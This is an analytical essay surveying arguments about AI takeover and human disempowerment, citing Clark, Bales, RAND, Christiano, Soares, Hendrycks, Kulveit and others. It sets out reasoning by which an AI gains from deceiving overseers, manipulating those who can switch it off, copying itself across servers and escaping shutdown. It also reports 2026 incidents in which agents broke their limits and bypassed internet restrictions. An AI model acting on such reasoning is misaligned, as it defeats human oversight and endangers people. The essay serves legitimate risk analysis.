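Clark starts with the kind of agent that Thorstad's argument leaves aside. His preprint of August 2026 tries to derive a motive for resisting human control without assuming which goals are common. Suppose an AI's goal takes time to achieve and would be worth 100 to it if nobody interfered. There is a 10 per cent chance that humans will override the AI, which would reduce that value by 80. Its expected value is then 92. Halving the chance of an override would raise this to 96. The gain doesn't depend on whether the goal is making paperclips or proving theorems, so Gallow's doubts about random goals don't apply to the derivation.

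The derivation instead requires the AI to regard its goal as settled, which for Clark means that it sees no value in humans correcting its goal or its mistakes. An AI that expected its overseers to catch its errors could have good reason to keep those overseers. Clark concedes that researchers dispute how common settled agents are. The AI must also count being overridden as a loss, which it would not do if it were trained to value stopping on request above finishing its task. The effect of training is therefore as important here as it was in the example with four outcomes.

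Where the conditions hold, Clark makes a good case that less human control would be useful to the AI. Whether the AI would act on this depends on what it would lose by doing so. In the example, halving the chance of an override is worth 4 to the AI. It gains by deceiving its overseers if the resulting loss, including the risk of discovery, is equivalent to 1, but does better to comply if the loss is 10. It might also make itself so useful that nobody wants to switch it off. Getting rid of humans would mean losing the people who supply its electricity and hardware. Clark calls the result an incentive rather than a prediction.

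Clark's most original claim is that an AI with good goals might still seek power over humans. A system that really aims at human welfare would have no reason to kill everyone. But the few people who can switch it off are a tiny part of humanity, and on some theories of welfare, manipulating them does very little harm to everyone else. The AI might then keep billions of people healthy and content while making sure that nobody ever used the switch. Clark identifies theories of welfare that would rule this out, including those on which living under unaccountable power is itself a harm. An AI that aimed only to make people feel happy would not have that reason to leave its overseers alone.

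## Could AI win, and would humans die or be ruled?

An AI could have strong reasons to escape human control but be too weak to do so. Dung includes success in his definition of "capable", while Carlsmith treats it as a separate premise. An AI that took control would not necessarily kill everyone. An army that captures a city can massacre the inhabitants, tax them or mostly ignore them, and an AI that had defeated humanity would have the same options.

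### Why an AI might win

The best-known argument is a comparison with other apes. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do with their forests. Dung attributes this to humans' superior cognitive abilities, and infers that AI far enough ahead of humans in the fields that matter could take control of them.

This leaves out most of the history. A person alone in a forest without tools would not subdue the local chimpanzees. Humans came to dominate the planet over thousands of generations, largely because they could pool their intelligence by living in large groups and teaching their children what earlier people had found out.

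Copies of an AI model could share discoveries much faster than humans can, because what one copy finds can reach the others within seconds. Signals also travel orders of magnitude faster through computer hardware than through neurons. If the systems were good at AI research, they could design stronger successors while humans were still working out how to respond.

AI systems trying to take power wouldn't have to start from nothing. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales points out that they already drive cars, trade stocks and operate military drones, and that they may come to outnumber people if manufacturers put them in every phone and television. Several systems, each better than humans in a different field, might take power together, so his argument doesn't assume a single superintelligence. Whether they would depends partly on whether people had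 anything to offer them and whether the systems could make more reliable agreements with one another than with humans.

An AI also doesn't need a body to get physical work done. Gang leaders run their businesses from prison by giving orders to people outside, and an AI with money could hire people who never find out who they work for.

### What could stop it

Hired staff are slow, and they can quit or go to the police. An AI would also depend on the people who run power stations, repair cables and make computer chips, and many of them would stop if they found out they were keeping it running. Robots could do this work instead. RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

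Some problems stay hard no matter how intelligent the solver is. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next year, because tiny errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast is useless. The reactions of eight billion people and their governments to an attack may be just as unpredictable. An AI planning a takeover might get only one try, like the engineers in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. It could practise deceiving individuals or breaking into companies, but not defeating every government at once.

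The AI might also have weaknesses it didn't know about. Bales notes that systems that seem superhuman can fail in ways no human would, and cites research in which specially trained opponents beat Go programs that play better than any person.

Those opponents were AI, and a rogue system would probably have to fight other AI too. Bales expects people to use whatever systems they still controlled, which might narrow the gap even if those systems were less sophisticated. People might also ally with some independent systems against others. All of this depends on which side the other systems take. None of OpenAI's agents alerted a human to the July attack on Hugging Face. However, most of the attackers were copies of one model, and systems from competing companies might have less in common.

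Dung thinks an AI clever enough to do great damage might wait until it was confident of winning, because a failed takeover attempt would warn everyone. But waiting is also risky for the AI, since its owners may replace it or a rival may overtake it. An AI that expected to lose its chance soon could have good reason to try despite poor odds, so humanity may well see some failed attempts first. People would then have to act on the warning, which they did not do after OpenAI's agents broke their limits in May.

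No system available today seems able to win. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, and that to do so they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. In the summer's incidents, agents did some of these things, but for days rather than years.

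### Switching off an AI that has spread

A rogue AI could be hard to turn off. As Vox explains, models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, and a rogue AI could copy itself to any other servers it could reach. Stopping it might then mean shutting down large parts of the internet. However, the largest models need specialised hardware, so they can run on fewer machines than an ordinary computer virus.

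*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by the RAND scientist Michael Vermeer, is a preliminary study of three last resorts: an electromagnetic pulse from high in the atmosphere, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools that would target the rogue system. Vermeer chose them because one country could in principle use them quickly and without anyone else's agreement.

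All three have drawbacks. A pulse strong enough to wreck the AI's computers would also wreck the electronics in hospitals and waterworks. An internet shutdown would stop payments and deliveries, and would make the defence harder to coordinate. AI tools would do the least damage if they worked, but people would have to trust them during an emergency caused by another AI. A government would hesitate to use any of these until it was sure the threat was real, and an AI could exploit the delay.

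Governments are poorly prepared to judge that. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control or on the best warning signs. Detection relies mostly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played the president's most senior security advisers. They had to work out what a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant for the United States and recommend a response.

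### What control over humans would consist of

Bales argues that humans would not necessarily lose power if AI systems became very powerful, because "power" has two meanings. Power *over* someone is the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, while power *to* do things is the capacity to act in a wide range of ways. One party's illegitimate power over another always comes at the other's expense, but power to do things need not. For example, a researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich can do more than before, and so can her patients.

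Instrumental convergence is about the power to do things, because that helps with almost any goal. To conclude that humans would be disempowered, anyone making the takeover argument must also show either that AI would seek power over people, or that it would gain or use its own abilities in ways that took something from people.

Bales describes three harms that people could suffer. *Domination* means that AI has illegitimate power over them, unlike the power of a basketball coach who orders players about with their consent and for their benefit. *Incapacitation* means that they can no longer get what they need to build decent lives, such as food, shelter and company. *Disenfranchisement* means that humans no longer influence the direction of civilisation. The takeover argument is mainly an argument that humans will be disenfranchised, which could happen even if daily life stayed comfortable.

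How bad the outcome would be depends heavily on the scope of the AI's goals. A system whose goal is to advise on one stock trade within the next minute has no use for the whole economy. A system that wants to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more resources and human labour, and might treat even slight human interference as a threat. Bales considers it an open question whether AI will develop such broad goals.

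An AI would have two main reasons to seek power over people. It could use their labour, and it could stop them from shutting it down or building a competitor. These reasons apply only within a certain range of ability, because a weaker AI couldn't control people, and a stronger one would do every job better than they can and have nothing to fear from them, so it would gain little by ruling them. Bales calls this range a "Goldilocks zone" and is unsure that it exists, because any system strong enough to dominate humanity may also be strong enough to ignore it. If AI improves gradually, it may dominate people only while it passes through the zone. People would still not be safe from an AI above the zone, because it could take the resources they live on.

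Even inside the zone, the AI might do better by trading. Nations often buy what other nations produce instead of seizing it, since war is expensive and the aggressor may lose. An AI that attacked people would risk retaliation from them and from any AI on their side, when it could get the same work done safely by paying good wages. Trade can also become a means of control, and Bales mentions critics who say this of the International Monetary Fund and China's Belt and Road Initiative. But someone who predicts disempowerment through trade has to explain how it would happen, which is harder than explaining conquest.

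Yudkowsky and Bostrom expect AI to become vastly more capable than humans and to pursue unlimited goals. Bales concludes that if this happens, the case that AI would radically disempower humans is fairly strong. But he finds the arguments for those assumptions speculative. He guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably, partly because people will act to prevent it.

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

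In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer describes a RAND study that he proposed and carried out with an engineer and a mathematician. They asked whether and how an AI could kill every human being, setting aside whether it would want to. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as success.

One study tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. A single convincing scenario would refute this, and the study looked for one in nuclear war, disease and deliberate climate change.

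Researchers found no way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads that nine countries own, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

Disease was a more plausible threat. A plague that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. Some communities would isolate themselves, so to cause extinction an AI would have to find and kill them after the society that supplied its electricity had collapsed. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the researchers could not determine whether a plague was a likely route to extinction, but could not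 rule it out.

Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and the researchers concluded that secretly releasing enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they were unsure what AI would contribute.

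The study is less reassuring than its best-known conclusion, that killing everyone would be very hard, because it supports that conclusion only for each method used alone. The researchers acknowledged that a capable enemy might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to the next.

*Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, likewise emphasises that people live in many different environments and are good at learning about threats and responding to them. This is a good reason to expect survivors after an asteroid strike or a natural plague, but a weaker one with AI, because an AI, unlike an asteroid, could search for people who had taken shelter.

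The RAND researchers concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had all four of these: the objective of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to deceive or persuade people for long enough, and the ability to keep running without people. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. A person could also supply the objective, in which case the danger falls under the argument about the people who use AI.

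The most questionable requirement is that the AI must *intend* extinction. It makes sense for the three methods RAND examined, since people would stop a half-hearted attempt or outlive it. But the AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe has no particular wish to kill anyone, and people die because it takes the resources they need to survive. Humans similarly destroyed most of the gorillas' habitat without planning to reduce the number of gorillas.

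Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, tighter limits on the dangerous gases, better monitoring for pandemics, and research on AI safety. All but the last would help just as much against a human attacker. He does not conclude that AI development should stop, because he thinks people value its benefits too much to give them up over a highly uncertain catastrophe.

### Control first, extinction later

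The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Netherlands' population of nine million, and the country surrendered. An AI that gained control of humanity in this way could then cause extinction by any method and at any speed, if that were its goal.

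This is a good objection to using the RAND study as evidence against a takeover. Most of the obstacles Vermeer describes come from people who hide, resist or keep watch, and a population under an AI's control might be unable to do any of these. The Dutch example is less useful for explaining how the AI would gain control. Germany had an army in the country to enforce the surrender, while an AI would need robots or human followers. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries defeated Germany. An AI that controlled the whole world would have no foreign armies to fear, but it would first have to win everywhere.

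The Observatory also complained that RAND had no reason to assume that a far more intelligent system would use only three methods. One reader replied that the critics should then describe a fourth. This dispute is hard to settle because no list can include a method that nobody has thought of, and an argument that relies on unknown methods is impossible to check. The Observatory admitted that its own scenario was speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

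### Would a victorious AI kill people?

Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment. People take up space and resources that an AI could use for its own goals, and killing them is a simple way to make sure they never interfere. He finds it hard to think of a reason an advanced AI that didn't need human labour would keep people alive.

Soares argues for the same conclusion in *But why would the AI kill us?*, an essay about an AI that is indifferent to humans and all other sentient life. He wrote it partly in response to Katja Grace's *We Don't Trade With Ants*, which disputes the common claim that a superintelligence would no more trade with humans than humans do with ants. Grace argues that ants could do plenty of useful work for people, such as cleaning hard-to-reach places, and that the main obstacle is that people can't talk to them. An AI could talk to humans, but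 trade protects people only while they can offer something the AI can't get using fewer resources by replacing them.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected to Soares's essay, arguing that an AI would give up very little by sparing humans. He guessed that an AI able to spread through space would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing them. If the AI built as fast as possible, it would wreck the human habitat and kill many people. He guessed that avoiding this would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

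With so few resources at stake, even slight concern for humans could be enough for an AI to spare them. Suppose an AI values everything it could ever build at 1 and the survival of humanity at one millionth. If killing everyone would gain it an extra billionth, human survival is worth a thousand times more to it than the resources it would give up. People treat gorillas a little like this. Most never think about them, but a few care enough to pay for reserves, and gorillas still exist.

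The calculation changes if people are a threat. If leaving them alive gave them one chance in ten thousand of overthrowing the AI, its expected loss from sparing them would be one ten-thousandth of everything, a hundred times the value it places on their survival. To spare them, the AI would need a way of making them harmless that took fewer resources than killing them. An AI securely in control could probably find one, such as keeping people away from advanced computers, but an AI still fighting for control might not. The argument that humans are an obstacle is therefore stronger during the takeover than after the AI has won.

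Soares replied that he had meant only to show what an AI with *no* concern for humans would do, and that he had little interest in debating whether it might have a tiny amount. This assumption makes his conclusion much easier to reach, because an indifferent AI has no reason to sacrifice even a little for humans. But the most important question here is whether a real AI would be completely indifferent. Its training on human writing and its makers' efforts to make it helpful are reasons to expect at least a little concern. That concern might be misdirected, though. An AI that valued human existence, but not human freedom or happiness, might keep a few hundred people in an enclosure.

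A bargain could work even if the AI did not care about humans. People who could still do the AI serious damage might agree to stop fighting in return for their lives and some territory. But they would have to rely on the AI to keep its side after they had given up their weapons. They would be safer if they kept some means of retaliation, or if other AI systems had an interest in enforcing the agreement.

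Christiano still thought a takeover would be dangerous. He put the chance that one would involve billions of deaths closer to 50 per cent than to 99 per cent, and complained that Soares had also failed to explain why it was not closer to 1 per cent. Ryan Greenblatt takes a similar position in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, where he writes that a large fraction of people would die but that literal extinction seems unlikely. He calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

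Greenblatt adds that most people should act much the same whether a takeover has a 10 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction. This is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to prevent a takeover, which would be terrible in either case. But the difference matters a lot to the claim that AI leads to extinction. If the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent using his lower figure and 9 per cent using his higher one, while the risk of disempowerment is 10 per cent in both cases.

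### Life under AI control

People who survived a takeover could live in very different conditions. An AI that still needed human workers might force them to run its power stations and factories. It would have a reason to keep them fit for work, as Butler expected of his machines, but only until robots could do the same jobs. An AI that wanted neither their labour nor their deaths might leave them on land it had no use for, where they could run their own villages but couldn't stop it from taking the land later. Other survivors might have excellent food, medicine and entertainment, but no say in any important decision.

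All of these are disempowerment if they are permanent, and the takeover argument applies to them if an AI would win and keep control, whether or not it would want people dead. This makes disempowerment a safer prediction than extinction, because showing that an AI would lose little by sparing humans does not show that it would lose little by freeing them. A free population might build a rival AI, so even an AI with some affection for people could have a reason to keep them powerless.

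Bales describes a much milder future in which humans keep most of the Earth and govern it themselves, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and humans have no influence there. The AI might leave them the planet because it cares about them slightly, or because they have weapons that would survive a first attack and deter conquest. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement but leaves open whether it amounts to disempowerment, since people could still build a flourishing civilisation. They would have a fair claim to be determining their own future if their own weapons protected them, but less so if their freedom depended only on the AI's goodwill, which it could withdraw.

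## Could competition remove humans without anyone intending it?

In the competition argument, humans lose control without anyone seizing it. Companies, armies and households each hand a little more to machines, for sensible reasons, until humans no longer decide anything important. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives the core of the argument in two premises: competition can produce results that every competitor dislikes, and AI may make competition more intense. A theatre audience can illustrate the first premise. If the front row stands up to see better, everyone behind has to stand too, and nobody ends up with a better view.

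This argument plausibly describes where AI leads, because neither a well-behaved AI nor a well-meaning user would be enough to prevent the outcome, although somebody would still have to build the AI.

### Will somebody build it?

The takeover argument assumes that AI able to disempower humanity will exist by 2100 if people can build it by then. Nobody has to want that ability in particular, because companies and armies look for the most capable system they can get, and at some point that system may also be able to disempower humanity.

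A company can have a reason to build something that it believes could kill everyone. Suppose it thinks superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of doing so, whoever builds it. If stopping its own project would stop all the others, it has an overwhelming reason to stop. If a rival will finish six months later anyway, stopping leaves the danger at 10 per cent and gives the profits to the rival. The company may also think it is more careful than the rival, which makes carrying on look responsible. An enforceable agreement binding all the companies would change this calculation.

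The number of groups able to build a dangerous system also matters, because all of them have to refrain. Only a few companies can train the most capable models today, but if know-how and cheap hardware spread enough for small groups to build a dangerous system, whoever was least worried about the danger would decide whether one got built.

Nuclear weapons are the usual example of successful restraint. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do, and no country has used one in war since 1945. But the United States used two that year, several near misses have followed, and the number of nuclear states has grown despite a treaty against it. AI is also harder to restrain because, unlike nuclear weapons, a powerful AI model could be worth a fortune to its owner, and experts disagree about whether it is dangerous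 at all.

Inspectors can look for large uranium enrichment plants, and for now they could look for AI projects in a similar way. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and enough electricity for a city, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But inspection would work only while dangerous systems needed this much hardware. A ban would have to become stricter as methods improved and hold for decades. These difficulties make the premise probable, though well short of certain.

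### The pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 tested the premise, because some AI developers were alarmed enough to slow down. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent bypassed its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its new model GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its permitted tasks in tests.

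On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days after the essay, and Google announced a new model on 30 September.

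Others saw less need to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not have to, although his company, Meta, had delayed a model over safety concerns. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. He and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force.

These pauses show that a company can stop despite competition. OpenAI gave up time and probably revenue without a law forcing it to. But the companies were responding to failures of their own systems, and their pauses did not bind anyone else. The August pauses lasted only weeks. In February, Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to halt development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, so competition would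 keep it going when it might otherwise have stopped.

A limit that bound both the United States and China, and that inspectors could check, would be much stronger evidence against the premise. Axios reported that in September the two governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and on further talks. The agreement could lead to such a limit, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds.

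### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

If many companies do build such systems, some will spread more than others. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the ones that spread most will tend to be bad for people. Evolution doesn't require genes, he points out. It requires only the three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin formulated, and AI meets all of them:

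1. *Variation.* Individuals differ. Companies will run many AI agents with different goals, abilities and restrictions.
2. *Retention.* Each generation resembles the one before. Developers build new models from older ones, or reuse their data and designs.
3. *Differential success.* Some variants spread faster than others. Firms copy the agents that work best and drop the rest.

Hendrycks's alarming conclusion depends on two further claims. The first is that competition will weaken people's control over which systems spread, leaving natural selection as the main force shaping AI. The second is that natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system intends. For example, male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered. The mother then mates again sooner, which helps the lion spread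 his genes even if he has no malice or knowledge of heredity.

Suppose one firm tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will usually earn more, and competitors will copy it. Or suppose a firm has one system that is easy to switch off and another that its daily operations depend on. The firm switches off the first when it cuts costs.

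Small advantages compound quickly. If firms copy unscrupulous agents 10 per cent more often than law-abiding ones in each generation, and the unscrupulous ones start as 1 per cent of all agents, they will be more than half after 50 generations and over 99 per cent after 100. A hundred human generations take more than two thousand years, but AI developers could produce a hundred generations of software much faster. The same compounding would almost eliminate unscrupulous agents if inspectors caught enough of them to make firms copy them 10 per cent less often.

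Hendrycks thinks competition has already eroded safety. Engineers could read the rules that IBM's chess program Deep Blue followed when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaZero taught itself chess, and later language models acquired abilities their makers had not predicted. At each stage, developers gave up some understanding in return for performance. This history supports his claim that competition weakens control, but it isn't evidence that the systems became more selfish. He also accepts that unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition and the selection that results from it.

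### Wild animals or domestic ones?

AI development almost certainly meets Lewontin's three conditions, but so does dog breeding. Boudry and Friederich use this comparison in *The Selfish Machine?* to argue that Hendrycks relies on two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI meets the minimal definition, then predicts the selfishness that comes from *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses who breeds. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing the aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. AI models are domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release.

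Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that people have bred dogs to fight and that an army might select AI for its ability to kill. They claim that the result depends on what the breeders want, even in a competitive market. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines that crash. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

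The comparison works best where the customer is the one harmed. An airline's passengers die in its crashes, but when an AI agent breaks rules to finish a job, its owner may benefit while someone else suffers. Breeders can also get traits they never wanted, as when people bred bulldogs for flat faces and got dogs that struggle to breathe. Similarly, OpenAI wanted agents that kept working on difficult tasks, and some did so by breaking into another company's systems.

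Boudry and Friederich discuss two other differences between AI and aircraft. AI has so many uses that regulators cannot list every way it might fail, and engineers understand it much less well than they understand aircraft. To the second point, Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders knew nothing about DNA either, although some of their potatoes were poisonous. They also discuss an AI that pretends to be docile so people will keep it. They argue that such an AI must already be selfish, which means its deception cannot explain how selfishness evolved. That answers Hendrycks but isn't very reassuring, because a faulty training score could produce a selfish motive without any natural selection.

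They agree with him about AI that "goes feral", copying itself and competing for resources without human supervision. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise predicts that people will decide which systems get computing power, "at least initially". Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people will keep making that decision. Boudry and Friederich add that an AI in charge of its own evolution might plan it carefully, so selection would not be blind. What happened to humans would then depend on what the AI was planning for, which is the problem in the takeover argument.

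### A mathematical model

A 2023 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, objected that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions through verbal arguments when he could have built a model. Lo and Zhao (2026) have since built one in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. They call an AI system "aligned" if it gives up some of its resources to serve people, and "self-directed" if it uses all of them to copy itself.

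Although AI systems depend on people, helping people doesn't always give an AI lineage an advantage, because a richer or larger human population supports every lineage, including those that did nothing to help. To spread, a helpful lineage needs a benefit that its competitors don't get. Lo and Zhao find one in shared failures. Copies of a model run the same software, often in the same data centres, so one fault can stop them all, and people can then choose which models to restore.

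A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. In a normal period every self-directed system leaves three copies and every aligned one leaves two. In one period out of ten, a fault wipes out the whole lineage except for the aligned systems, which people restore. If *f* is the aligned share, the lineage multiplies by 3 − *f* in a normal period and by *f* after a fault. Its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of these numbers:

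0.9 × log(3 − *f*) + 0.1 × log(*f*)

This is highest when *f* is 0.3, so selection favours a mixture in which 30 per cent of the systems help people. A lineage with no aligned systems grows fastest until its first fault and then dies out, while one in which every system is aligned survives but grows more slowly than it could.

The advantage is fragile. The best aligned share in the example falls to zero if people restore systems without checking which ones helped, or once the lineage can restore a quarter of its self-directed systems by itself. Lo and Zhao derive both kinds of limit for their own model. They also find that people may stop checking, because whoever checks does the work while everyone shares the benefit. Very strong penalties for systems that look self-directed may also backfire by favouring systems that only appear aligned or that evade control.

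Even when selection favours some help for humans, that help may not be enough for them to survive. In the model, AI that can grow without people may eventually drive the human population to zero. AI that cannot restore itself does not, because its numbers fall as the human population declines, which reduces the harm it does. One of the model's assumptions is that self-directed AI harms the human population, so the model cannot show that real AI would. It does show that the outcome depends on whether AI still needs people and whether people reward the systems that help them.

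A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), adds that AI able to direct its own improvement could adapt faster than natural selection allows. If its goal were mistaken, it could also arrive sooner at the behaviour that goal rewards, without correcting the mistake.

### Gradual disempowerment

Humans could lose control even if every AI system did what its user asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make this case in six steps:

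1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work, people lose some of their influence in both respects.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI will be better at pursuing those rewards.
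5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money buys political influence and political influence brings in money.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy and about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for wages, and because she earns money from her own job. If AI did all those jobs more cheaply, most people would lose both their income and their value to employers. A firm that kept a person in charge of each decision would be slower than its rivals. People would also stop training for work they expected machines to take over, which would give firms another reason to buy the machines.

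Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose the economy grew a hundredfold while the human share of income fell to 5 per cent. People would be five times richer on average but have little influence over what the economy produced. This relative disempowerment might feel like prosperity. It would become absolute if AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford food.

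Governments have also depended on people as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. It could also have automated police that always followed orders. Norway is a partial counterexample because it stayed democratic after becoming rich from oil, but it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

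The argument about culture is more speculative. A belief that kills everyone who holds it dies out with them, which has limited how harmful ideologies can become. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, spread and read most of what circulated. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and users found that a few lines of prompting could make other companies' models behave like Sydney.

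Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments responded by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. They say that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system obedient to its designers isn't enough.

### Would people let it happen?

The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story leaves out society. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that speeds up the process but none that slows it down, and imagine people drifting towards catastrophe without serious opposition. History includes strikes, political movements and sudden changes of direction. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to make them powerless might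 revolt before it does.

This is a good reason to doubt that the process would be smooth. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that resistance would weaken over time. A strike works because the employer needs the workers, and a protest works partly because the police might change sides. If machines replaced both workers and police, people would lose this leverage, so they would have to resist before that happened. Conflict could also make matters worse, because a government that feared its rivals or its own citizens might automate faster. Jedlička shows that more futures are possible, which lowers the probability of this one, but he doesn't show that people would usually win.

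AI Impacts raises a simpler objection to the fear that humans will lose control to more competent machines: people already own software that is far better than they are at many tasks, and it hasn't disempowered them. But that software does only particular jobs. A spreadsheet doesn't replace its owner, the customers and the tax office, so past experience offers little reassurance about AI that could do nearly all jobs.

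If AI obeyed its owners and they kept making the important decisions, most people might lose power, but humanity as a whole would not. The result would be rule by a small group, one of the outcomes in the human-use argument. Kulveit and colleagues expect even the owners to lose control, because work done by AI may be too fast and complex to supervise, and any owner who insisted on understanding it would fall behind competitors.

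Their best-supported claim is that states and economies have historically depended on human work. They have to assume that laws, votes and property rights would fail once that dependence ended, and that the loss would be permanent. The argument would fail if countries coordinated to keep people in enough important jobs and offices. Such an agreement would have to bind competing countries, because one country acting alone could become poorer and weaker than the others.

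### Sutton's case for succession

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that humans will inevitably hand over to AI. He gave his reasons in four steps on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
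3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that either AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed present-day humans. This is a weaker claim than a prediction of extinction, because the enhanced humans might be descended from everyone alive today.

The step about disunity is plainly true now, but the conclusion requires it to stay true for as long as it takes to build superintelligence. The steps about research are forecasts, which are plausible given the progress so far, but Sutton doesn't prove them. The last step is the most doubtful, because greater intelligence often doesn't bring greater power. The cleverest people in a country rarely govern it, for example. His claim would be more convincing about a very large gap in ability, like the one between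 humans and gorillas. The argument depends on the first step, disunity, because coordinated restraint would break it at the third.

Sutton welcomes this outcome and suggests that people could think of AI as their offspring and take pride in what it achieves. Hendrycks quotes the AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who is also untroubled that humans "will not remain the crown of creation". Hendrycks finds such views deeply alarming and accuses their supporters of confusing evolution with progress. He adds that even someone who wanted AI to fill the universe should not rush, because a delay would lose at most a few galaxies a year, while a mistake could ruin everything.

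Even if succession is inevitable, it may not be good. Parents who are proud of their children don't usually expect the children to displace them by force. An AI that cared about what people valued might be a successor in Sutton's sense, but an AI that turned the planet into paperclips would satisfy his four steps equally well.

### Can anyone control a superintelligence?

Restraint matters even more if Yampolskiy is right that no one can control a superintelligence indefinitely. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeyed literally might brake in the middle of a motorway, while a more sensible one would pull over safely. A car that understood him better might guess that he needed a toilet and drive to a petrol station. A car that made decisions for him might take him to a gym because he needed the exercise. Yampolskiy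 argues that people become safer but less in control as they hand over decisions, and that no arrangement gives them both complete safety and complete control.

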